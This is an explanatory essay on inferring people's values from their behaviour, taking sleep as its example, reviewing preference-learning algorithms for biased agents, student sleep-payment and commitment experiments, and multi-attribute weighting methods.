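*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) had already presented a model that estimates values, false beliefs and temptation together. Its input is the routes people take through a small grid town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. One walker takes the shortest route towards the café but goes into a donut shop just before reaching it. Someone who only wanted a donut could have gone to the other branch, which was closer. Another walker takes a longer route to the café that avoids this temptation.

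The model estimates how much the walker values each place, what they believe about which places are open, how strongly they discount the future, whether they foresee their own discounting, and how random their choices are. Each restaurant offers an immediate reward and a delayed one, so a donut can be tempting at the door and disappointing later. The prior treats all values within fixed limits as equally likely.

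According to the model, the first walker either chooses very randomly or failed to foresee the temptation. In the second case, they must value the café more than the donuts, since they headed for it, but not much more, since they gave in. Alice's last-minute finish put similar limits on R.

This method can do better than one that uses only the final choice, because a walker who changes direction reveals something about the original plan. A similar case for sleep might be a person who sets the alarm, gets into bed at half past ten and then opens a laptop, a sequence that a total of six hours' sleep would not show.

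Evans and colleagues checked whether the model's inferences made sense by asking people to make them too. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that a walker knew the town and had gone to the vegetarian café on earlier trips. They rated temptation as the best explanation for the donut and avoiding temptation as the best explanation for the detour. In the second experiment, people had no such background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The model also ranked temptation lower, because that explanation works only for a narrow range of values.

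The third experiment is the most relevant to inferring values. A walker ends up at a donut shop on two trips and at a vegetarian café on one. A model without temptation infers a preference for donuts, while the full model gives a 59% probability that the walker prefers the café. Of 50 human judges, 54% thought the walker preferred the café.

That is weak support, because 27 people out of 50 is about what coin tosses would produce, and Evans and colleagues' reported uncertainty of 7 percentage points either way includes an even split. The 59% also depends on the prior, and rises when the researchers assume in advance that very random choices are less likely. More importantly, the walkers were invented, so nobody could check what they wanted. Agreement with human judges shows that the model's assumptions about temptation partly match people's. Evans and colleagues called for other ways to evaluate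 such algorithms.

### The student who lost sleep and missed the deadline

A list of biases can also omit the one that explains a person's behavior. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and misses the deadline anyway. Psychologists call this kind of underestimate the planning fallacy. An algorithm that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant acting on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

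Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias from data. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, predicting what a person will do from a map and the rewards on it. Once the network has learned how someone plans, the researchers can infer the rewards on a new map by adjusting them until the predicted behavior matches what the person did.

Estimating values and biases together requires assumptions. The first is that the person plans the same way in similar situations, but this alone still allows the upside-down explanation from the last section. Shah and colleagues tried two ways of adding to it. In one, they gave the algorithm information about what the person wanted in some of the tasks. In the other, they assumed that the person was close to optimal, first training the network on simulated optimal behavior and then adjusting the planner and the rewards together.

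For sleep, the night before an early flight might serve as a task with a known goal. If a person who clearly wants to catch the plane still goes to bed too late, an observer learns something about how they plan. But the person may plan differently on an ordinary night. Shah and colleagues call their first assumption strong because people may have different biases in different kinds of tasks.

They tested the methods on simulated people moving around small grids. Some were optimal, and others were shortsighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. The score is the percentage of the maximum reward that someone would collect by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards.

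| How the algorithm treated the planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67% |
| Assumed to be optimal apart from random errors | 80% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned, starting from optimal behavior | 86% |
| Learned, with no such start | 3% |

Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. But without known rewards or a near-optimal start, the score fell sharply, so the data alone barely helped separate wants from planning.

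The neural network was also an imprecise planner. With optimal simulated people, the two learning methods scored about 87% and 86%, while an exact model of the person scored 98%. Even for simulated people who gave in to temptation without foreseeing it, an exact planner that ignored the bias scored 96%, compared with 91% for the better learning method. On these grids, a method often only had to identify the best square, which a person reveals by eventually reaching it, whatever their bias. Ignoring bias is a bigger problem when inferring values from someone's bedtime, because the bias changes the bedtime itself. Shah and colleagues concluded that methods for learning biases would, for some time, need to draw on what people already know about those biases.

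A simpler approach is to estimate only how random someone's choices are. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues first gave people tasks with known goals and used the results to set a rationality level, which is 1/σ in the logit rule. They found that overestimating rationality does more harm than underestimating it. If someone makes a choice 2 units worse than the best one, the rule gives that choice a probability of at most 14% when rationality is 1, but at most 0.005% when it is 5. When rationality is set too high, a single mistake can make the observer almost rule out the person's true values.

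Fitting the rationality level improved the inferred rewards for simulated people who were shortsighted, but not for those who overestimated their chances of good outcomes. The level that fitted an optimist on one task often didn't fit them on another. A single rationality level also can't represent mistakes that all go in the same direction, such as always going to bed later than planned.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

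Researchers have since relaxed the assumption that people choose well in several ways, each of which needs something else to take its place.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, take the values as known and infer the bias. In their simulated driving task, reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a traffic cone loses 10 and hitting a parked car loses 100. Drivers can attend to only some objects, because each one takes mental effort, and they may have a habit of overlooking one kind. From 125 trips by each of 1,000 simulated drivers, the method estimated a tendency to ignore cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Parked cars affect the score so much that drivers usually notice them despite the habit, which leaves less evidence of it. If sleep works similarly, a bias might be easiest to measure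 on nights when little depends on sleep. But the method requires knowing how much the person values sleep, which is what an observer of the six-hour night wants to find out.

In other work, the judgment about what counts as a bias comes from a language model. Developers of AI systems commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns which ones they prefer. The usual version gives every comparison the same rationality level. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary it. A language model estimates the probability D that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and a formula converts this into a rationality level:

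rationality = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

Here θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply rationality falls as D rises past it. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a rationality of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05, so the second choice has very little influence on training.

Horter and colleagues used questions designed to trigger biases, and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of two question sets, an AI model trained with a fixed rationality level gave the right answer less than 2% of the time. With the variable level, it was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training.

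How much the results improved depended on how well the judge recognized each kind of bias. For the 21 kinds that it recognized with over 85% accuracy, results improved by more than 80 percentage points. For the four that it recognized less than 55% of the time, they improved by at most one point. So the method applies the judge's existing line between bias and value rather than discovering one in the raters' choices. The researchers could check that line because the questions had right answers. One question was whether a woman is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist, and the first can never be less likely. There is no answer key for whether someone should sleep six hours or eight. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but defend the method by saying that they reinterpret choices only where long-running experiments have shown people to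 be less rational.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires no description of the bias. For each person, the observer sets a limit on how far their behavior could fall short of the best possible, and keeps every reward function consistent with that limit. If several people share the same goals, the observer keeps only the reward functions that fit all of them.

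In the example day, the range of possible ideal nights depends heavily on the declared limit. Under the logarithmic formula without floors, sleeping six hours instead of the ideal 7.74 is as bad for the person with b = 0.7 as losing 19 minutes from their day. If the observer declares that people's mistakes lose them no more than 20 minutes, any ideal night from about 4.3 to 7.8 hours fits. With a limit of five minutes, the range is about 5.1 to 6.9 hours, which excludes this person's true ideal.

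Observing more people can narrow the range, as long as they make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested this on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated person knew only one. They measured how far the best route under the inferred rewards fell short of optimal. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one person to 0.043 with 20. A standard method that fitted all the behavior together barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. Present bias suits this approach less well, because it makes nearly everyone go to bed too late, and people don't all have the same ideal night. If the limits are unknown, as they may be in practice, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance.

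*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people will eventually choose well, rather than that they already do. In one version, a person's average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero as they gain experience. An observer can then do well by assuming that whatever the person did last time is best. But the researchers prove that no method can reliably learn how strongly such a person prefers that choice to the alternatives. Someone who has settled on eight hours of sleep may find seven almost as good or much worse, and can behave the same way in both cases.

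In another version, people learn the true value of each option but keep choosing by the logit rule, so the frequencies do reveal the strength of their preferences relative to the noise. Both versions suit a new parent working out a routine or a student in the first weeks of a job. Neither allows for a bias that experience doesn't remove. If someone has stayed up too late every night for ten years and regretted it every morning, an observer using these methods would conclude that they had learned they like staying up late.

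## What sleep experiments show about trade-offs and bias

A ten-year diary of short nights can't show whether the person wanted them, but researchers can also run experiments. They have paid students to sleep, offered them penalties for staying up late, and collected their plans at different times of day. Different explanations for a six-hour night lead to different predictions about how people will respond.

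Paying for a commitment device would be the clearest sign of present bias. A commitment device is a restriction or penalty that people impose on their own later choices, such as a timer that cuts off the internet at eleven. Someone who is content with six hours of sleep has no use for one, and neither does someone whose baby wakes at four. But a person with present bias who fully expects to keep tonight's plan won't pay for one either, so a refusal reveals little.

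| | Considered choice | Present bias | Underestimates the benefit of sleep | Can't sleep more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeps longer for about $5 a night | Often | Often | Often | No |
| Accepts a penalty for staying up late | No | If aware of the bias | No | No |
| Plans an earlier bedtime in the morning than in the evening | Only if something changes | Yes | Only if something changes | Only if something changes |
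| Regrets late nights | Seldom | Often | After learning the cost | Seldom |

The strongest evidence concerns the first row, which does the least to separate the explanations.

### Paying students to sleep

Giuntella and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, in which $4.75 payments came with 19 extra minutes of sleep a night. Over seven semesters, 1,149 students at the University of Pittsburgh wore Fitbits, wrist trackers that estimate sleep from movement and heart rate. At the start, they slept at least seven hours on about 44% of weeknights. The payments, reminders and feedback together raised that share by 11.5 percentage points over four weeks. In the weeks after the payments stopped, the treated students still slept about eight minutes longer than the control group.

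In *Why Don't We Sleep Enough?*, Avery, Giuntella and Jiao (2022) studied 508 students at Oxford and Pittsburgh who wore Fitbits and set their own targets for bedtime and sleep. Payments for meeting the targets made students 13% more likely to sleep seven to nine hours and 16% less likely to sleep under six. Average sleep rose by only five to seven minutes, though this estimate is imprecise.

Even people with no present bias might accept such an offer. Suppose the example person's ideal night really is six hours. In the logarithmic formula without floors, sleeping seven hours is as bad for them as losing six minutes from their day, provided they can rearrange the rest. If they value their time at $20 an hour, that is a loss of about $2, so they should accept $4.75. The loss is small because a small change to the day that suits them best makes it only slightly worse.

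This result also depends on the formula. With floors of 5, 8 and 3 hours, the same change is as bad as losing 23 minutes, or about $7.50, and this person would turn the money down.

The payment gives some idea of what staying up was worth to the students. On the 11 or 12% of nights when it changed what they did, whatever they gave up was worth at most $4.75 more to them than the extra sleep. On the 45% of nights when they didn't earn the money, staying up may have been worth more to them than the sleep and the $4.75 combined, or they may have tried and failed to sleep, or had no choice.

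The timing of the payment also mattered. In the first three semesters, Giuntella and colleagues compared several versions of their program with a control group:

| What students received | Extra sleep per weeknight | Increase in nights of seven hours or more |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders, feedback and same-day payment | 18 minutes | 12.6 percentage points |
| Reminders, feedback and payment at the end of the study | 11 minutes | 8.5 percentage points |
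| Payment at the end of the study only | 11 minutes | 8.0 percentage points |
| Reminders and feedback only | 7 minutes | 2.9 percentage points |

Ordinary impatience can't explain the difference between the first two rows. Students waited at most about nine weeks for the delayed money, and at 5% annual interest, that wait makes $4.75 worth about four cents less. Present bias could explain the difference, but so could doubt about whether the money would come, or the encouragement of a small payment every afternoon. The difference may also be partly due to chance, since the p-values for comparing immediate with delayed payment range from 0.047 to 0.093. The researchers also found little evidence that the payments' effect on sleep depended on the time preferences they had measured at the start.

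### What students gave up

With the Pittsburgh payments, students' late-night screen time fell by an average of 11.5 minutes a day, not counting screen use for studying. The time they spent studying, working and socializing hardly changed.

This is quite different from what the logarithmic formula predicts. The students began with 321 minutes of studying and 172 minutes of screen time a day. If 19 extra minutes of sleep had come from all waking activities in proportion to their length, as the formula predicts, studying would have fallen by about six minutes and screen time by three to four. The students gave up more screen time than that, and less study time.

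The pattern fits present bias, but it also fits unbiased choice. Screens are the usual late-night temptation, and Reed Hastings of Netflix once told investors, "We're competing with sleep, on the margin." An unbiased person who had to free 19 minutes would also give up the least valuable ones first, and those might well be screen time, such as the end of a third episode. The evidence that screen time fell was only marginal after Giuntella and colleagues adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested.

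Avery and colleagues found a larger fall in screen time, about 40 minutes. If the trackers were accurate, sleep rose by only five to seven minutes, so most of that time went to something else. The screen-time figure is probably rough, because it comes from diaries in which students recorded almost eight hours of sleep a night, over an hour more than their Fitbits did.

Extra demands on people's time don't always reduce screen time. Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020), in *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, had 209 students complete dull computer tasks over two weeks. When students were randomly assigned more tasks, they spent less time on average studying and working and more time watching television. After extra time moving sliders on a screen, a student may not feel like opening a textbook. An observer therefore can't assume that an hour of sleep replaces the same activities as another demand on the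 person's time would.

The sleep payments also raised the average course grade by 0.075 points on a four-point scale, and by slightly more in lecture courses. ScienceAlert's *A simple change to sleep directly boosts academic performance study reveals* gives a range of 0.075 to 0.089 for the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*. The manuscript reports a similar but less certain gain in the next semester and no gain in the semester after that.

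The students gave up a few minutes of video and got better grades without studying more. The gain was about a quarter of the difference in grades between students with above-median and below-median high-school records. If they had known about this trade, it is hard to see why they would have needed $4.75 to make it, unless they thought the videos were worth the lower grades. But they may not have known, in which case their bedtimes before the payment reflected a wrong belief, and good information might have been enough to change them.

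Some evidence supports that last possibility. The students who slept more felt better able to cope with stress, but they were no happier, and at the end of the semester they were no less anxious or depressed. If late nights had been making them miserable against their own better judgment, we might expect a larger effect, although 19 minutes is a small increase in sleep.

### Ideals and regrets

In the experiment where students set their own sleep targets, over 90% said their ideal night's sleep was more than seven hours, but only 43% slept seven to nine hours at the start. Avery and colleagues asked the last of their six groups about their ideal sleep in a typical week of the term, so that students would consider what competes with sleep, and 91% named at least seven hours. The researchers acknowledge that students may still have described how much they would sleep with nothing else to do.

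The demands of the term seem to explain part of the gap. When the term ended, students in the control group slept about 30 minutes longer without being paid to, a larger increase than payments produced in either experiment. If weak self-control were the only cause, we would expect students to watch even more television once they had no nine o'clock class.

Among students in the last group who had gone to bed later than their ideal at least once in two weeks, about 82% said they had regretted it, and 55% said they regretted it most of the time. These regrets are harder to reconcile with a considered choice. Still, someone who is tired in the morning has already enjoyed the evening, and may regret the late night without being willing to give up the evening. A fairer test would also ask people who went to bed on time whether they regretted missing the party.

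Regret is most useful for ruling out the simplest rational explanation, that people know how staying up late will affect them and are content with the trade-off. It can't show how much earlier they would go to bed if they could decide in advance.

### Choosing a harder target than necessary

Each Monday for three weeks, the paid students chose a bedtime target between 10 p.m. and 1 a.m. and a sleep target between seven and nine hours for the next four nights. In the main American version, students began each week with $15. They gained $3.75 for each night they met both targets and lost $3.75 for each night they missed either.

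A student who cared only about money would always choose the easiest targets, 1 a.m. and seven hours, because they gave the best chance of earning it. But suppose a student wants to be asleep by midnight and expects to be tempted by another episode. A 1 a.m. target gives them no financial reason to close the laptop at midnight, whereas under a midnight target the episode would cost them $7.50, because they would lose $3.75 instead of gaining it.

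About 60% of the students chose a stricter target than necessary at least once, and they missed these targets more than half the time. On about a third of the nights, they lost money they would have earned by choosing the easiest targets. Avery and colleagues put this loss at about $10 a week, but the expected loss was closer to $3, because only one of the three weeks, picked at random, determined a student's pay.

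People may choose carelessly when the expected loss is small. Avery and colleagues discuss earlier work by Carrera and colleagues, which found that people without present bias may still take up commitment contracts because they are unsure what the contracts are worth to them or think they ought to want them.

Careless slips can't fully explain the students' choices over the three weeks. If every student had the same chance of choosing a stricter target by mistake each week, that chance would have to be about 26% for 60% of them to do so at least once. Only about 17% would then choose a stricter target in at least two weeks, and 2% in all three. The actual figures were 41 to 43% and 20%. The same students kept choosing strict targets, so they either wanted them or consistently misunderstood the payments.

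A survey of the last group suggests that both were true. Of the students who had chosen a stricter target and answered the survey, 92% said they had done it to motivate themselves, and only 2% said they had wanted to please the researchers. But only 60% said they knew they might be giving up money, so the others weren't knowingly making a costly commitment.

Some students in the experiment could also choose between a contract that paid $3.75 for each successful night and one that paid the same but took away $3 for each failure. Only 7% chose the second, few enough that ordinary mistakes might explain their choices.

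Some of the other 93% may still have had present bias. Someone who expected to fail on 55% of nights, as students with strict targets did, would expect to lose $6.60 in penalties over four nights. Even someone who knew they had present bias might think that too much to pay for the extra motivation, especially if homework or a noisy roommate could also make them fail. Others may have been certain they would succeed and seen no point in a penalty.

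Students who chose stricter targets were 8 percentage points more likely to sleep seven to nine hours, after the researchers adjusted for the students' earlier sleep. We can't tell how much of this difference the targets caused, because a student who has just decided to take sleep seriously would probably both choose a strict target and go to bed earlier. In another version of the experiment, setting targets with no money attached had no significant effect on students' sleep.

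### Morning plans and afternoon plans

A better test for present bias compares the plans that similar people make at different times before bedtime. In the morning, a student still feels the effects of staying up too late, and the temptation to do it again is hours away. By late afternoon, that temptation is closer.

Avery and colleagues therefore sent their surveys at random times between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m. Of the students who answered before 3 p.m., 51% chose a bedtime target earlier than 1 a.m., compared with 42% of those who answered later. People who answer their email promptly may also go to bed earlier, so it is fairer to compare students by when they received the survey, which was random. Students who received it before noon were 8.6 percentage points more likely to choose the earlier bedtime. The researchers used the random sending times to estimate that answering before 3 p.m. raised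 this likelihood by 17 points.

This is the best evidence in these experiments that plans change as the evening approaches, because it doesn't rely on what people say they want or on who chose to take part in a commitment scheme. A student might have a good reason to change a plan, such as hearing in the afternoon about a new assignment or a postponed deadline. If students had judged their evenings correctly in the morning, we would expect good and bad news to roughly balance out. An average shift towards later bedtimes suggests that they either have a present bias or underestimate how much will get in the way.

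The targets covered four nights and only the first was close, so the test probably understates how much a plan for tonight would change. It also doesn't measure what people choose at the moment that matters, such as at eleven at night when the next episode is about to start.

### How well students know their own sleep

People who overestimate how much they sleep may see no need to change. *We paid college students about $5 a night to sleep* (Good.is, 2026), written by the researchers, reports that two-thirds of the students in the larger experiment said they usually slept seven hours. Trackers showed that only about a third did so on at least three nights out of five.

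Avery and colleagues rewarded students for accurately predicting their sleep over the next two weeks. The students predicted an average of 7.5 hours a night but slept an average of 6.9. About 55% of them overestimated by at least half an hour.

This gap seems to come mainly from students' optimism about the future, though part of it could arise because some predicted time in bed rather than time asleep. When students reported on the week that had just ended, their average was 6.81 hours, almost the same as the trackers' 6.85, so they seem to have understood what counted as sleep. In the other Pittsburgh experiment, students were asleep for 93.5% of the time they spent in bed, so a student who correctly predicted 7.5 hours in bed would sleep for only 7.0.

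Short sleepers appeared to misjudge their sleep the most. Among those who averaged less than seven hours, 47% had reported at least half an hour more than the tracker recorded, compared with 11% of the others. Some of this difference comes from tracker error. If a tracker misses half an hour of someone's sleep, that person is more likely to count as a short sleeper, and even an accurate report from them will look too high.

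Students were also overconfident about meeting their targets. In each of the three weeks, between 64% and 70% expected to succeed on more nights than they did, even though the researchers told them how they had done the week before and paid them for correct predictions. Some students might have made optimistic predictions deliberately, as a commitment device. Someone who predicts four successes has one more reason to go to bed on the fourth night.

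People may misjudge how short sleep affects them, as well as how long they sleep. The students rated the risks of sleep loss as lower for themselves than for the average person of their age. Some people do cope better than average, but a whole sample of students is unlikely to. The laboratory volunteers who slept six hours a night made a related mistake when they failed to notice their own decline.

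In the 2025 journal version, Avery and colleagues describe the results as consistent with both overconfidence and a present bias that people are partly aware of. Overconfidence can offset the effect of present bias in an experiment, because an overconfident student expects to meet even a strict target and sees no need for a penalty, however strong their present bias is. Among overconfident students, choosing stricter targets was not associated with better sleep.

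Overconfidence also makes it harder to infer values from a six-hour night. Someone who sleeps six hours but believes they sleep seven and a half may be weighing an evening with friends against losing a little of an adequate night's sleep. An observer can learn little from their bedtime about how they would weigh the same evening if they knew they were already short of sleep.

### Evenings that turn out busier than expected

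Overconfidence might even produce reversed plans with no present bias at all. Breig and colleagues set out to test this. In their model, a student has ten tasks to divide between Monday and Wednesday. Each evening may also bring interruptions, which the model measures in tasks. A crowded evening is disproportionately unpleasant, so its cost is the square of the total. On Monday evening, the student chooses the number of tasks to do now, m, to make this as small as possible:

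(m + tonight's interruptions)² + b × (10 − m + interruptions expected on Wednesday)²

A value of b below 1 means present bias. In the morning, when both evenings are still in the future and look equally busy, the best plan is five tasks on each. If b is 0.7 and there are no interruptions, the student does about 4.1 tasks on Monday evening and leaves the rest for Wednesday. But an unbiased student does the same if Monday brings interruptions worth 1.8 tasks and they expect none on Wednesday. One unexpectedly busy evening is bad luck, but if evenings are regularly busier than the student expected, the student is too optimistic.

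Telling students about their own past behavior should affect these two types differently. Students with a present bias learn that they can't trust themselves, so they should want more commitment. But they still find tonight's work just as unpleasant, so they should put off just as much. Optimists learn that Mondays are busy, so they should plan less work for Mondays and have less to put off.

Each task in the experiment was to move 19 sliders to given positions, which took a little over a minute. On Monday morning, students divided ten tasks between the two evenings, and they could change the division that night. They could also commit to their morning choice by agreeing to do extra tasks. Committing raised the chance from one in five to four in five that the morning choice would count. At the start of the second week, a random half of the students saw how many tasks they had put off in the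 first week and how their actual bedtimes compared with their planned ones.

For each task a student had put off in the first week, this information reduced the number they put off in the second by about 0.4. It also raised the number of extra tasks they would accept in return for commitment by about 0.4. The first result is evidence of optimism and the second of present bias, and Breig and colleagues conclude that both matter. They classified 39% of the students who had changed their plans as optimists, 25% as having a present bias, 21% as having both, and 15% as having neither.

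These percentages are much less reliable than they look. The researchers classified each student by comparing them with one similar student who hadn't received the information. They checked whether the informed student had reduced their delays more and whether that student's demand for commitment had risen more. If both comparisons were coin tosses, each of the four groups would contain 25% of the students. There also can't have been many students to classify, because only about 30% of the sample had changed their plans in the first week.

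Half of those had moved work forward to Monday rather than back to Wednesday. On average, students put off almost no work. In the first week, 28% of students were willing to do at least one extra task to be bound by their morning plan, but 22% were willing to do one to stay flexible. So the slider tasks give little evidence that procrastination was widespread, although the effect of the information suggests that some students tended to procrastinate.

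Students did, however, go to bed an average of 38 minutes later than they had planned, a difference far too large to be chance. They had no financial reason to plan accurately or to keep to the plan, so this is close to what happens on an ordinary night. Most of them also erred in the same direction, which noise alone wouldn't produce.

Students who had seen their record were 13 percentage points less likely to go to bed later than they predicted. This result is consistent with optimism, but it doesn't show that anyone slept longer, so present bias could also explain it. A student with a present bias could learn from the record, predict a later bedtime, and then stay up as late as before. It would be useful to know how many minutes earlier the students went to bed.

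Even when someone reverses a plan only because it was too optimistic, how they spend the night doesn't match what they wanted at noon. But the choice at night may then be the better informed one. Someone who planned to be asleep by eleven and then found a problem set due in the morning has reason to stay up. An assistant that enforced the noon plan would harm this person, though it would help someone who was about to watch another episode.

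### When more sleep isn't available

Avery and colleagues asked students who had missed their targets for the most important reason. Of these students, 47.5% named something they had preferred to do, 47.5% named outside demands such as homework or caring for someone, and 5% said something had taken longer than they expected. The 5% figure suggests a smaller role for optimism than the slider experiment does, though people who habitually underestimate how long things take may not realize they do so.

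The question didn't separate present bias from a considered choice. When students could give several reasons, 65% chose an answer that covered both being unable to resist Netflix and preferring to do something other than go to bed. Outside demands don't always rule out a bias either, because a student who has to do homework at midnight may have put it off that afternoon.

Schedules provide clearer evidence of a limit on sleep. If teenagers slept exactly as long as they wanted, they would go to bed later when school started later and sleep the same amount. Dong (2026), in *Will Teens Just Stay Up Later If School Starts Later?*, points to national data suggesting that they don't simply stay up later, so early starts had apparently been keeping their nights short. Such effects vary a good deal, however. Giuntella and colleagues cite a study of university students in Vietnam in which starting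 classes an hour later added only about four minutes of sleep.

Some people can't get much more sleep even if they go to bed early. Giuntella and colleagues report that low-paid workers in a trial in Chennai, India, were asleep for only about 70% of the time they spent in bed. In *The economic consequences of increasing sleep among the urban poor* (2021), Bessone and colleagues report that sleeping longer at night did not raise these workers' productivity, but daytime naps improved their attention and well-being.

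Giuntella and colleagues suggest that more sleep helped the students in Pittsburgh, but not the workers in Chennai, because the students slept better, began closer to seven hours a night, and took part for longer. If an extra half hour of broken sleep doesn't raise a worker's output, then a worker who gets up early to earn more isn't making a mistake about productivity, whatever the long-term effects on their health.

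Broken sleep also means that each hour of sleep takes more time in bed. To sleep seven hours, a worker in Chennai would have to spend ten hours in bed, while a student in Pittsburgh would need about seven and a half. In the logarithmic formula, a person who puts a weight of one third on sleep spends eight hours in bed in either place. The student then sleeps 7 hours 29 minutes and the worker 5 hours 36 minutes. An observer who divided the worker's sleep by 24 hours would infer a weight of 0.23, and would mistake the effects of a noisy or uncomfortable room for a lack of interest in sleep.

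## Asking people to state their trade-offs

If a six-hour night doesn't show how much someone values sleep, an observer can ask. Decision analysts, who help people and organizations with difficult choices, ask about definite amounts, such as an hour and a half of sleep against $60,000 a year. A general question like "How important is sleep to you?" isn't enough, because a person can truthfully answer "very" without indicating whether they would take a pay cut for another hour of it. Even with definite amounts, the answers depend a good deal on how the analyst asks.

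### When a weighted sum is allowed

Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with multiple objectives*, first published in 1976, is the classic account of multi-attribute utility theory. The analyst lists the attributes that matter, such as pay and sleep, and scores each option on each of them, usually with 0 for the worst level on offer and 1 for the best. The value of an option is then a weighted sum:

value = w_1 × score_1 + w_2 × score_2 + …

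The weights add up to 1. Smith and Dyer (2021) explain in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* that, with three or more attributes, such a weighted sum can represent someone's preferences only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. This means that how the person trades some attributes against each other never depends on the levels of the rest.

Sleep and work can easily break this condition, because tired people get less done. Suppose a freelance translator finishes ten pages an hour after eight hours of sleep but only eight pages an hour after six hours, and values each page as much as six minutes with friends. The translator would give up 60 minutes with friends for another hour of work after eight hours of sleep, but only 48 minutes after six. The exchange rate between work and friends depends on sleep, so no weighted sum of scores for sleep, hours worked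 and time with friends can correctly represent the translator's trade-offs.

The analyst can fix this by listing pages translated instead of hours worked. But sleep can be both an end in itself and a means to other ends (Kay et al., 2023). Once pages are on the list, the weight on sleep should therefore leave out sleep's effect on pages. A translator who forgets this when answering will count that effect twice.

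Tiredness doesn't always cause this problem. If the translator cares about the logarithm of the number of pages, then hours and sleep enter the sum as separate terms, as they did in the earlier model of sleep and wages, so the trade between work and friends is the same on a tired day as on a rested one.

Smith and Dyer mainly warn that an analyst can get the sum wrong even when the attributes are independent. They imagine a person who values a life at its quality, times the square root of its length in years, times some function of yearly consumption. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. If the analyst asks which quality is halfway between 0.2 and 1, the natural answer is 0.6, but the correct one for the sum is about 0.45, because the person would give up as many years to get from 0.2 to 0.45 as to get from 0.45 to 1. An analyst who adds up scores based on the natural answer for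 each attribute may rank the options in the wrong order.

The mistake matters less over a narrow range. Between 6 and 7.5 hours of sleep, the two midpoints are only about 3 minutes apart (6 hours 45 minutes and about 6 hours 42 minutes), so we can use straight-line scores for sleep in the next example with little error.

### Two jobs and two swings

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked people to choose between two jobs. One pays $80,000 a year and allows about 7.5 hours of sleep on work nights. The other pays $140,000 but allows only about 6. The researchers didn't ask for weights, but the pair conveniently illustrates swing weighting.

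The respondent first imagines a job with the worst of both, $80,000 and six hours of sleep. They can improve either the pay or the sleep to the better level, and say which they would improve first. Suppose they pick the pay. That swing, from $80,000 to $140,000, gets a score of 100. They then score the swing from 6 to 7.5 hours of sleep by comparison, and say 60. Dividing each score by the total of 160 gives weights of 0.625 on pay and 0.375 on sleep. The value of the extra sleep in money is:

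(0.375 / 0.625) × $60,000 = $36,000 a year

An hour and a half a night over 250 work nights is 375 hours, so this person values an hour of sleep at $96. They should take the second job, and would take it for anything over $116,000.

It isn't obvious what a score of 60 means to the person who gives it. Smith and Dyer quote the economist Mark Machina, who would respond to a request to compare strengths of preference by asking what the request meant. An analyst can give the score a meaning by turning it back into a choice. If the score implies that $80,000 with 7.5 hours of sleep is as good as $116,000 with 6 hours, but the respondent prefers one of them, the score should change.

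Now suppose the second job pays only $100,000. The pay swing is a third of its former size, so it should score about 33 against 60 for sleep. The weights become 0.357 and 0.643, and the sleep is still worth $36,000. But if the respondent thinks of weights as a statement of what matters in life, and keeps 0.625 and 0.375, the calculation gives a different result:

(0.375 / 0.625) × $20,000 = $12,000 a year

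The value placed on the same sleep fell by two-thirds because a different job was on offer. An adviser using these weights would recommend the six-hour job for an extra $20,000, although the respondent had in effect said they would need $36,000.

### People adjust too little

Most people in experiments adjust their weights to the range only partly, and often they adjust them little or not at all. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) summarizes the results with an index that is 1 if people adjust fully and 0 if they don't adjust at all. In experiments by von Nitzsch and Weber, the index ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. Beattie and Baron found no adjustment in five of six experiments. The exception used made-up scales of leadership and interpersonal skill, which gave people no basis for setting weights except the range.

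The method of asking makes a large difference. Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared three methods. According to Monat's summary, the range-sensitivity index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weights, and between 0.63 and 0.78 with trade-off questions, which ask for amounts that would make two options equally good. An observer should therefore avoid asking how important something is in general, but even the better methods leave an error.

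The index can understate that error. If the respondent makes only half the correct adjustment, lowering the score for the smaller pay swing from 100 to 67 instead of 33, the sleep is then worth $18,000. That closes only a quarter of the gap between $12,000 and $36,000.

Monat gives an example of how this can spoil a decision. A buyer puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the scores are stretched to fill the whole scale and the weights aren't adjusted, the cheapest car wins easily, even though another $200 would buy a car that is better in every other way. The buyer cares a lot about price, but the prices differ too little to justify that result.

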